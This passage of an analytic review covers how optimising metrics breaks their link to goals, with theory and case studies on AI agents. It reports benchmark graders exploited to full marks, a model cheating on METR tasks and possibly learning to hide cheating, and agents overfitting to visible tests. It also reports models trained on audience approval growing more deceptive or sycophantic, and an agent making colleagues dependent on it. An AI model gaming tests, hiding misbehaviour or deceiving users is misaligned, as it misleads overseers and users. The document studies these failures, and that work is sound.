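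Sharma and colleagues then checked whether users liked such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average only when there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had been distorted, and those signs often included regret.

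User approval is therefore a poor measure of benefit, since people whom an AI has misled often don't know it. Training on approval can make this worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. The evidence is limited because few people rate their conversations, and nobody rated the answers Claude might have given instead. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Using it to choose among Claude's answers to 360 artificial prompts had little effect on how often the chosen answers were disempowering.

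### Separating delegation from lost ability

Relying on a tool is often sensible, and a metric that penalised every lost skill would count against most useful inventions. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. Similarly, a developer who will use Trio only once has little reason to master it.

An evaluator could ask people, before they start using an agent, which skills they want to keep or learn. The evaluator would test those skills without AI at the start and again some months later, then use difference-in-differences, as He and colleagues did for pull requests. The agent's effect on skill is the change in skill, $\Delta K$, for people with the agent minus $\Delta K$ for similar people without it.

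Suppose a programmer who uses an agent wants to stay good at debugging. Over six months her debugging score falls from 70 to 60, while comparable colleagues without the agent go from 70 to 75, so the effect is −15 points. She may have forgotten even more of Trio's commands, but that doesn't count if she had said she was happy to leave them to the agent. The comparison also detects missed learning. A trainee who improves from 40 to 45 while comparable trainees without the agent reach 60 has missed out on 15 points.

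The test should pay people for correct answers, because Liu and colleagues' participants were more likely to give up, and someone who won't try can look the same as someone who can't do the task. It should also include some of the agent's faulty work. A programmer who no longer writes code by hand has delegated only the writing if she can still spot bad code, but she depends on the agent, whether or not she meant to, if she can't tell good code from bad.

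When other people rely on a user's skill, the user shouldn't be the only one who decides whether to keep it. A doctor might be content to let software find polyps, but if she loses the skill, her patients could be harmed on a day when the software isn't working. So the hospital should decide which skills she has to keep, and test her on them.

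## Why optimising a metric breaks its link to the goal

A hospital can learn something about its doctors' skill by testing them without the software. If it begins to promote doctors on the results, some will practise for the test, and the results will show less about how they treat patients. The same could happen to any of the measures described so far. Goodhart's original remark was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark doesn't explain why. The reason matters because pushing a score higher sometimes merely stops helping, and sometimes leaves the system worse off than if nobody had tried to raise the score.

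### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, so it affects every inexact metric. Suppose a company tries 50 coding agents for a week each and keeps the one with the most useful merged patches. The winner is probably better than average, but it probably also had a lucky week, so the company should expect a lower count next time.

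Extremal Goodhart occurs when pushing a metric to high values moves the system into conditions where the metric's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. At the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as the volume grew, so a merge became weaker evidence that anyone had judged the change worthwhile.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone improves a metric without acting on whatever linked it to the goal. Projects with attentive maintainers tend to have short review queues. A bot that closes every pull request after a week also shortens the queue, but it doesn't make maintainers more attentive. An action can even undo the relationship it relies on. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, but builds so many in one area that they change the wind.

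In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the metric for their own goals. If a project pays for each bug fixed, a contributor can add bugs and then fix them. This is called the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Adversarial Goodhart can also happen without a bounty. A vendor that knows buyers compare agents on one benchmark can release whichever of its test versions scored highest on it. Buyers then choose among agents that vendors selected partly because they got lucky on the benchmark.

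The mechanisms often occur together. Noise is the easiest to analyse, and analysing it shows how reliable a high score is even when nobody games the metric.

### How much of a high score to believe

Let $M$ be the metric, $V$ the goal and $X$ the error, so that

$$M = V + X.$$

(The goal needs its own letter because system value, $G$, is itself only a measure.) Suppose the goal and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measuring everything from its average, a score of $m$ predicts a goal of

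$$E[V \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{\operatorname{var}(V) + \operatorname{var}(X)}.$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in the goal. If the goal has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8, and an agent that scores 3 above average is probably about 2.4 better than average. If the error variance is 4, the fraction is 0.2, and an agent with the same score is probably only about 0.6 better than average.

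*Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the same fraction to choosing the highest scorer from $N$ candidates, and calls the part of the gain that isn't real "pure gaming". That name is misleading, because the extra points in this model come from luck. But the calculation shows how much a more accurate metric helps. With an error variance of 0.25, picking the best of 100 candidates yields an expected real gain of about 2.2, while matching that gain with an error variance of 4 would require testing more than a million candidates.

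In this model, the goal keeps rising however strong the selection is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this the benign case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. But as the cut-off rises, the correlation between score and goal among the remaining candidates falls towards zero. These candidates are far above average as a group, but their scores are nearly the same, so the score hardly shows which of them is best.

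They also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If the two have a covariance of $c$ (positive when they tend to rise together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls), the fraction becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(V) + c}{\operatorname{var}(V) + \operatorname{var}(X) + 2c}.$$

With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, this is −0.25, so a score of 3 predicts a goal 0.75 below average. Such a metric is negatively correlated with the goal even before anyone optimises it. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude these cases by requiring the goal to vary more than the error.

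### Why broad metrics tend to have larger errors

A measure of effects on a whole project will usually have more noise than a test suite, for three reasons.

The effects take time to appear. Code that nobody can safely change may cause no trouble for a year, but the company has to choose an agent this month. It will therefore use an early sign of trouble, such as a complexity score, and the mismatch between that sign and the eventual trouble adds to the error.

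Weekly totals also vary for reasons unrelated to the agent. In the example of three coding agents and one reviewer, this variation could easily hide the harm agent C did in any one week.

When a project improves, the agent may also not be the cause. It could be a new maintainer or a quiet month. He et al. had detailed records of one company, but their estimates of AI's effect on output still depended heavily on the method.

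Averaging over time reduces the noise. Sixteen independent weeks of data would cut an error variance of 4 to 0.25, so a score of 3 would predict a gain of 2.4 instead of 0.6. Real weeks aren't independent, though, and averaging can't capture harm that hasn't happened yet or correct for gains that the evaluator has credited to the wrong agent.

Narrow metrics aren't safe either. A test suite gives nearly the same result every time, but it leaves out some of what makes a patch good, such as whether anybody wanted the change. Rerunning the tests doesn't reduce the error from those omissions. A designer who switches from tests to project-wide outcomes accepts more noise in order to leave less out.

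### When errors can be enormous

Very large errors are so rare under a normal distribution that they hardly matter, but under some other distributions they are common enough to matter. Suppose 10,000 candidate agents have true values spread evenly from 0 to 10. A counting fault adds between 100 and 1,000 points to the scores of a random 1% of them, and the metric is exact for the rest. Picking agents at random gives an average true value of 5. Picking the top 10% by score raises the average to 9.1, but picking the top 2% gives only 7.5, and picking the top 1% gives 5 again because all of those agents have scores inflated by the fault.

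A distribution is heavy-tailed if values become rare only slowly as they get more extreme. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out what happens when a metric is optimised, for several combinations of goal and error. In the table, "power-law" is a common kind of heavy tail, and an exponential error has a thinner tail. The last row comes from an example they built to show how bad the result can be.

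| Goal | Error | Expected goal as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of the goal | Keeps rising |
| Power-law | Power-law with a thinner tail, independent | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power-law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| No lower limit | Tail is heavier where the goal is worse | Can fall without limit |

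In the third row, further gains vanish, so selecting harder wastes effort but does no damage. In the fourth row, the goal rises to a peak and then falls back to where it started. An independent error can't do worse than that in the limit, because a candidate that wins through error alone is no more likely to be bad than good. The goal can end up below its starting point only if large errors go together with bad outcomes.

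Selecting for a higher score can make the goal worse when the same behaviour inflates the score and does the harm. An agent that floods a project with trivial patches gains merges and uses up the maintainer's time, and the more patches it sends, the more the merge count overstates its value. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the expected goal falls to its minimum of zero as the cut-off rises, and it falls faster when the tail is thinner. Once the cut-off is high enough, doubling it reduces the expected goal to about a quarter with a tail exponent of 3, and to about a sixteenth with an exponent of 5. This happens because, when the tail is thin, only a very poor candidate can produce an error large enough to pass the cut-off.

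The two papers define "strong" and "weak" Goodhart's law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it "strong" when score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, which includes the fourth row. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal goes to its minimum, so the fourth row is "weak" by their definition. A claim that a metric suffers from the strong version is therefore unclear without the definition.

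El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how strictly to select. If the correlation between metric and goal is 0.99, choosing fewer than about the top 14% may backfire, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume a bounded goal with power-law errors, and if they applied everywhere, they would rule out nearly every hiring process and benchmark. In an example where the goal also had a power-law tail, problems began only at about the top one in four million, whereas the rule predicted about one in 256 for errors of that size.

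The shape of the errors therefore matters a great deal, but few people have measured it. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, and subtract a penalty if the language model strays too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose some absurd answer receives a score of a million. A language model that gives this answer once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 100. The penalty is small because the model's behaviour has hardly changed, but the model is no more useful than it was. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough can make the model as useful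 as desired.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring about those two models. However, they think the errors probably aren't independent of usefulness in practice. Tests of reward models that read one answer at a time also provide little evidence about the errors in a measure of a market or a software project.

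### When to stop

If optimising a metric first helps the goal and then harms it, stopping at the right moment would avoid the harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for that moment in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. They generated small simulated worlds, gave each a random true reward, and made ten proxies for it by mixing in increasing amounts of a second random reward. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward reached a peak and then fell.

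That figure depends on how they mixed the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real metrics. Their explanation of the fall is more widely useful. They treat all the agent's possible ways of behaving as points inside a many-sided solid. The proxy rises fastest in one direction and the true reward in another. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, optimising the proxy raises both at first. Eventually the agent reaches a face of the solid, because it can't do any more of something, and has to move along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. Each new face turns the path further from the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, and at some point the true reward may start to fall.

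This gives a rule for stopping. Suppose the true direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. If the path has turned by an angle $\varphi$ from the proxy, it could be as much as $\varphi + \theta$ from the true direction, and the true reward can fall once that exceeds 90 degrees. With $\theta = 30°$, the agent should stop when its path has turned by more than 60 degrees. At that angle, each unit of change in behaviour raises the proxy by half as much as it would in the best direction, since $\cos 60° = \sin 30° = 0.5$. In general, the agent should stop when

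$$\frac{\text{gain in the proxy}}{\text{change in behaviour}} < \sin\theta \times (\text{the fastest rate at which the proxy could rise}).$$

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because it stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle $\theta$ could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

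The larger difficulty is knowing $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it by comparing the proxy with a costly direct check, such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't locate the breaking point in advance and therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. They also think the harmful case is plausibly the default, because the better outcomes require narrow conditions. Their claim about the breaking point is fair for a general-purpose system whose goal nobody can check directly. Whether harm is the default depends on a judgement about how common the bad conditions are, since the theorems they cite only show what follows if those conditions hold.

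Even a correct estimate can go out of date, because a system in use changes the people and data it deals with. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the program underestimated how quickly taste drifts. Its correlation with the real goal, the user's satisfaction, was 0.8, which most evaluators would welcome. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version available scored 56,539. The simulation clearly illustrates how a measure that works on recorded data can fail in use, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it suggestive rather than compelling, and they chose how much the measure underestimated the drift.

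### Raising a contribution score by weakening the baseline

A difference score subtracts what the system would have achieved without the agent, so an agent can raise its score by lowering that baseline. The score is open to this manipulation even though the subtraction makes it seem harder to fool than a count of merged patches.

Suppose a project merges 6 useful patches a week with agent A and 3 without it, so A's difference score is 3. A then reorganises the build scripts so that its colleague can't release anything without its help. The colleague loses time, and output falls to 5 patches a week. Without A, the colleague would now be nearly stuck and the project would merge only 1, so A's score rises to 4.

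| | With A | Without A | A's difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| After the colleague becomes dependent | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The project has lost a patch a week, but A's score has gone up by 1. The score rises whenever the baseline falls by more than the system's value does. The difference score tracks system value only while the agent can't affect the baseline, and A can affect it here.

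The Shapley value has the same weakness. If A working alone would produce 2 patches a week both before and after, its Shapley value rises from (2 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5 to (2 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3. Switching A off in randomly chosen weeks wouldn't expose the problem either, because the project would produce only 1 patch in each week without A. Comparing the project with its state before A arrived would give 5 − 3 = 2, which correctly shows a decline, but that comparison becomes less reliable as the project changes for other reasons.

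A doesn't need to plan any of this. If a developer trains A on its difference score, training will reinforce whatever raised the score, including habits that happen to make others depend on A. Human colleagues can become dependent without any change to the build scripts. If a programmer forgets how to debug, the project would do worse without A, so A's score rises.

High contribution scores therefore need checking. MetaGPT's product manager scored high partly because it came first in the process. In a team that has worked together for months, a high score alone can't show whether an agent does valuable work or has become hard to bypass.

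### Is reward hacking unavoidable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further and claim to prove that any optimised agent will neglect whatever its evaluation doesn't cover. They start from assumptions that they think no researcher could deny. They assume that good work has several qualities, that an evaluation captures only some of them, and that the agent responds to the evaluation and has limited effort to spend.

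In their model, the agent divides its effort among the qualities according to these weights:

$$\text{weight on quality } i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures it}\\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is how much the quality matters, $r_i$ is how much the evaluation rewards it, and $\lambda$ is the share of the agent's behaviour that follows the evaluation instead of the real goal. Unmeasured qualities always get less weight for their importance than measured ones, so the agent puts too little effort into them and the result falls short of the best possible. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved much the same about employees in 1991, as Wang and Huang acknowledge.

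The conclusion follows, but it depends on more than the stated assumptions. The model requires $\lambda$ to be above zero, which means the agent doesn't fully share the goal. It also treats each quality as requiring separate effort, though in practice clearer code may both pass more tests and be easier to maintain. Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps weaken the effect.

How a score weights each quality matters more than how many qualities are measured. If a single overall score weighted every quality exactly as the goal does, an agent that maximised it would produce the best possible result. Yet the paper counts such a score as only one dimension, which implies that it would leave the agent almost uncontrolled. The proof needs some qualities to have no effect on the score, or the wrong effect. That is true of practically every real evaluation, because nobody knows the right weights,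 but it doesn't follow merely from the evaluation being finite.

The proof also doesn't show how large the loss is. Suppose a patch has two equally important qualities, passing the tests and being easy to maintain, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation measures only the first quality and rewards it at its true weight. Splitting the effort evenly would produce the best patch.

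| Share of behaviour that follows the evaluation ($\lambda$) | Effort spent on maintainability | Loss compared with the best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |

All three agents count as reward hackers under Wang and Huang's theorem. The first one has a fault that no user would notice.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Skalse and colleagues use a stricter definition, which counts something as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy lowers performance on the true objective. Even the third agent in the table may be far better than it was before training, so a proof that optimisation never reaches the ideal doesn't show that it does harm.

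In Wang and Huang's second theorem, each tool an agent uses adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that work together. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring 55 things to check and 100 tools bring 5,050. An evaluation team that adds five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This is a good reason to expect gaps when evaluating agents with many tools.

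The paper then concludes that hacking gets worse without limit as coverage shrinks. This doesn't hold in general, because it assumes that distortion always grows as coverage falls, which the first theorem doesn't establish. In the square-root example with many equally important qualities and $\lambda$ at 0.5, the loss is 5% when the evaluation covers half of them but only 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred, because there is so little measured work to attract the agent's effort. The loss would grow if the evaluation put enormous weight on the few qualities it did measure. The paper reports no experiments, but it suggests giving the same model more tools and seeing whether the qualities nobody checks get worse.

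*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that the loss can be large, but relies on much stronger assumptions. Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent knows its environment and finds the behaviour that maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes. They also assume that pursuing an arbitrary objective this effectively would usually be far worse than acting with no knowledge at all. For example, an agent managing software for a power grid would struggle to get one pull request accepted if it knew nothing, but a highly capable agent with the wrong objective could rearrange the whole grid. Under these assumptions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. The same flawed score produces valuable results if the agent's capability is limited by the right amount. Marklund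 and colleagues add that most reward hacking in earlier research was benign, and that developers could typically fix it by changing the objective.

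## What happened when metrics became targets

Companies and researchers have optimised both narrow metrics, such as passing a test suite, and broader ones, such as sales or user approval. Using a broader metric has offered little protection against gaming, even though thousands of people might seem harder to fool than a checking program, which can be fooled by a single trick.

### Full marks without doing the work

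In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a benchmark's score an agent could get without doing any of its tasks. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent (Claude Code in these experiments) to study a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write a program that exploits them. The exploit has to work in an ordinary test run, using only what a model being tested could see and do.

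BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. It also found 219 separate flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is a poor measure of how exposed a benchmark is, because one flaw that affects every task does more damage than dozens that affect one task each. The worst flaws came from basic design choices, such as letting the agent work in the same environment as the grader.

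A second coding agent then repaired the benchmarks, and BenchJack attacked them again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of repair cut it from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. The others mostly had faults that only a redesign could fix.

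Zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but a different attacker might still find some. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may miss the same flaws. The audit also doesn't measure how often agents cheat when asked to do the task, because its agent was told to cheat. Wang and colleagues cite one model that did cheat on the task, IQuest-Coder-V1, which got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying the fixes from the project's history.

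### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

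| How to count the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, which is METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

How to score a cheating attempt depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants a working program gains nothing from a faked pass, so for her the attempt is a failure. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case counting a failure understates its ability. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

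METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

The rate of detected cheating could itself become a bad target. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this model misbehaved so openly, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. If a developer trains a model until no more cheating is detected, that result alone doesn't show whether the model has stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

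### When the agent can't reach the grader

Better-designed tests leave less to gain from cheating. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Mercor, gave agents 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The grader runs separately from the agent's workspace and scores the finished work on cases the agent has never seen. Fourteen models tried each task eight times, for a total of 2,912 runs. The models tried to cheat in only 38 of these runs (1.3%), and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Eight attempts to cheat in other ways earned some credit, but removing that credit didn't change any model's rank.

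The agents still fitted their work to the practice cases they could see. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, their work scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the practice ones. When asked to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of the Python language, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them. This broke no rule, but it is of little use for other programs.

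Part of the 18-point gap comes from the benchmark's design rather than from agents fitting their work to the practice cases. On two tasks, the practice data deliberately came from different machines or regions, and without those tasks the gap is 12 points. Comparing models gives better evidence of fitting, because they all faced the same cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35 points, about twice the median for the others, and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if the benchmark had used only the practice cases.

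Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on two tasks and told some of them to test each change against the practice cases before keeping it. Those agents more often left their work unchanged, but they scored no better on the hidden cases.

### Training models to win customers, votes and likes

Hidden cases work when someone can say in advance what a good result is. That is harder for a sales pitch, so a company will usually judge one by how customers respond. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on audience response and checked whether the models became less honest. The title comes from an essay in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

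The experiments used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements based on the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For all three tasks, the models were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote competing messages. An audience of 20 simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, compared two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience chose and the reasoning that led to that message. In text feedback, their own method, it also learns to predict each audience member's thoughts.

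Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. "Gain" is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Setting | Model | Gain | Share of messages flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
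| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

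The paper's best-known figures come from its abstract, which mostly pairs results from different models or training methods. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two versions of Llama. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3% increase and raised deception by only 5.7%, while text feedback produced the 14.0% rise and increased sales by 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Qwen's vote share rose by 2.4 points. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method: a 7.5% gain in engagement, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

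Many of these percentages also describe changes in very small numbers. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The 188.6% rise is much less likely to be chance, because about 49 posts contained disinformation instead of 17. But Llama's posts won more often after training while containing less disinformation.

### How the study detected deception

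El and Zou's measures of harm depended on how they worded their questions to GPT-4o. For disinformation, they asked whether a message introduced any number that wasn't in the source. This test flags an invented death toll, but also a correct figure from general knowledge, and it misses false claims that contain no numbers. For populism, they asked about charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which a candidate might use sincerely. For sales, they asked whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, which isn't quite the same as asking whether its claims were true.

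GPT-4o did well on four of the five questions when its answers were checked by hand on 20 messages per question. But only ten of each 20 messages were harmless, and ten correct verdicts can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 2%, which would be enough to explain most of the flagged sales pitches. A steady rate of false alarms wouldn't produce an increase by itself, but it makes an increase of three pitches hard to interpret.

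There was also no comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from further training of any kind.

### From simulated audiences to real ones

The simulated audience came from an odd set of short biographies that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won about as often as before, or more often. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but some harms didn't carry over even to this second simulated audience. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

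The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, at least for sales. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches that Llama had written before and after training with text feedback, and they preferred the later version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But they didn't spend any money, and the test didn't cover elections or social media.

It also didn't show how people would react to a false claim they had discovered. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The simulated shoppers had only the pitches to go on, so an invented detail could win them over without penalty. El and Zou accept that real users might recognize fabrication and punish it. Customers can also return a product, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator.

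The experiment gives good reason to expect that training on audience response can make a model less truthful even when its instructions forbid it. It does not reliably show how much deception comes with a given gain in sales. The gain would not last if every seller trained its model this way, because each win in a head-to-head contest is another seller's loss. Market shares would even out, but any extra deception would remain. Similarly, in Willis and colleagues' simulations, copying the highest-scoring agents spread selfish strategies.

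### User approval and GPT-4o

User approval can also fail as a target, though it looks safer than sales because it comes from the person the assistant is supposed to help. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal.

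When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, it rates each answer using several reward signals, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

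OpenAI then tested the combined update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares a new version given to a small group of users with the old one. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the users' response rather than the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

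The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as training. If people tend to give a thumbs up to answers that agree with them, a model trained on those ratings will learn to agree, and people will then rate it highly in the test. The testers noticed something because they judged the model against a description of how it should behave, not by whether they enjoyed talking to it.

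The timing of the feedback was also part of the problem. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs up records how someone feels about an answer just after reading it. If the answer encourages her to quit her job, she may feel differently a month later, but nobody asks her to rate it again.

This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became. It also doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change user approval caused. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested had little effect, so we shouldn't assume that every approval signal does this much damage.

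### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had tried a more ambitious target seven years earlier, in January 2018. It announced that it would rank posts in news feeds to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that Facebook's ranking formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. An angry argument could therefore score higher than a friend's holiday photos, because it can produce more long comments. The Journal also reported that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts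 towards outrage and sensationalism.

Facebook replied that the change was meant to encourage interactions between family and friends, which research had linked to well-being. It also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. That is a fair response to the claim that the ranking caused political polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that publishers changed what they posted to suit the formula. The evidence for that charge came from internal research and complaints by political parties, not from a public experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

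The goal was broad, but the formula counted clicks and comments. Sales and thumbs-up ratings are similarly narrow. These measures can cover millions of people, but they record only one or two things about each person and leave out whether the sales pitch was true or the advice was good. Covering more people doesn't add that information. A benchmark that an agent can pass by cheating is further from its goal than any of these measures, but it is easier to fix because an engineer can inspect the work and see that the agent hasn't done the task.

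None of the metrics in these cases subtracted harm to others, as a well-chosen system value would. The cases show that a metric can be gamed even with a broad audience, but they don't show how an agent would behave if its score fell whenever it misled someone.

### Pull requests that improve a profile

Contribution counts on GitHub have become a target even though nobody set them as one. A project's GitHub page shows its contributors' faces, and each user's profile shows how much they contributed each day. Neil (2026) points out in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that recruiters and employers look at both. Neil, who maintains open-source software, suspects that many of the pull requests he now receives are attempts to improve a profile.

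Neil describes a contributor who had done almost nothing on GitHub from late 2018 until a few weeks earlier, and then sent three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in the comments of his project's code. Claude had made the corrections. They were harmless and accurate, but the code had plenty of known problems that mattered more. Neil closed all three pull requests because he didn't want a place on the contributor list to become a reward for asking an AI to fix typos.

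He sees the same pattern in security reports, since public notices about security flaws traditionally credit the people who found them. His project has become more selective in response, and sometimes declines to issue a notice for a minor flaw. This discourages people who only want credit, but a careful researcher who finds a minor flaw may also get no recognition.

Neil inferred the motive without asking, since he closed the pull requests without comment. Fixing a typo is also a common first contribution for beginners. His account of the incentive is believable, but we can't tell from it how many people respond to that incentive.

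People don't always pad a count when it becomes a target, either. He and colleagues found no sign that engineers with a target for merged pull requests split up their work to meet it. Perhaps employees are more careful because they have to keep working with the people who review their code, while a stranger can send three pull requests and leave.

### Gaming by agents and gaming by people

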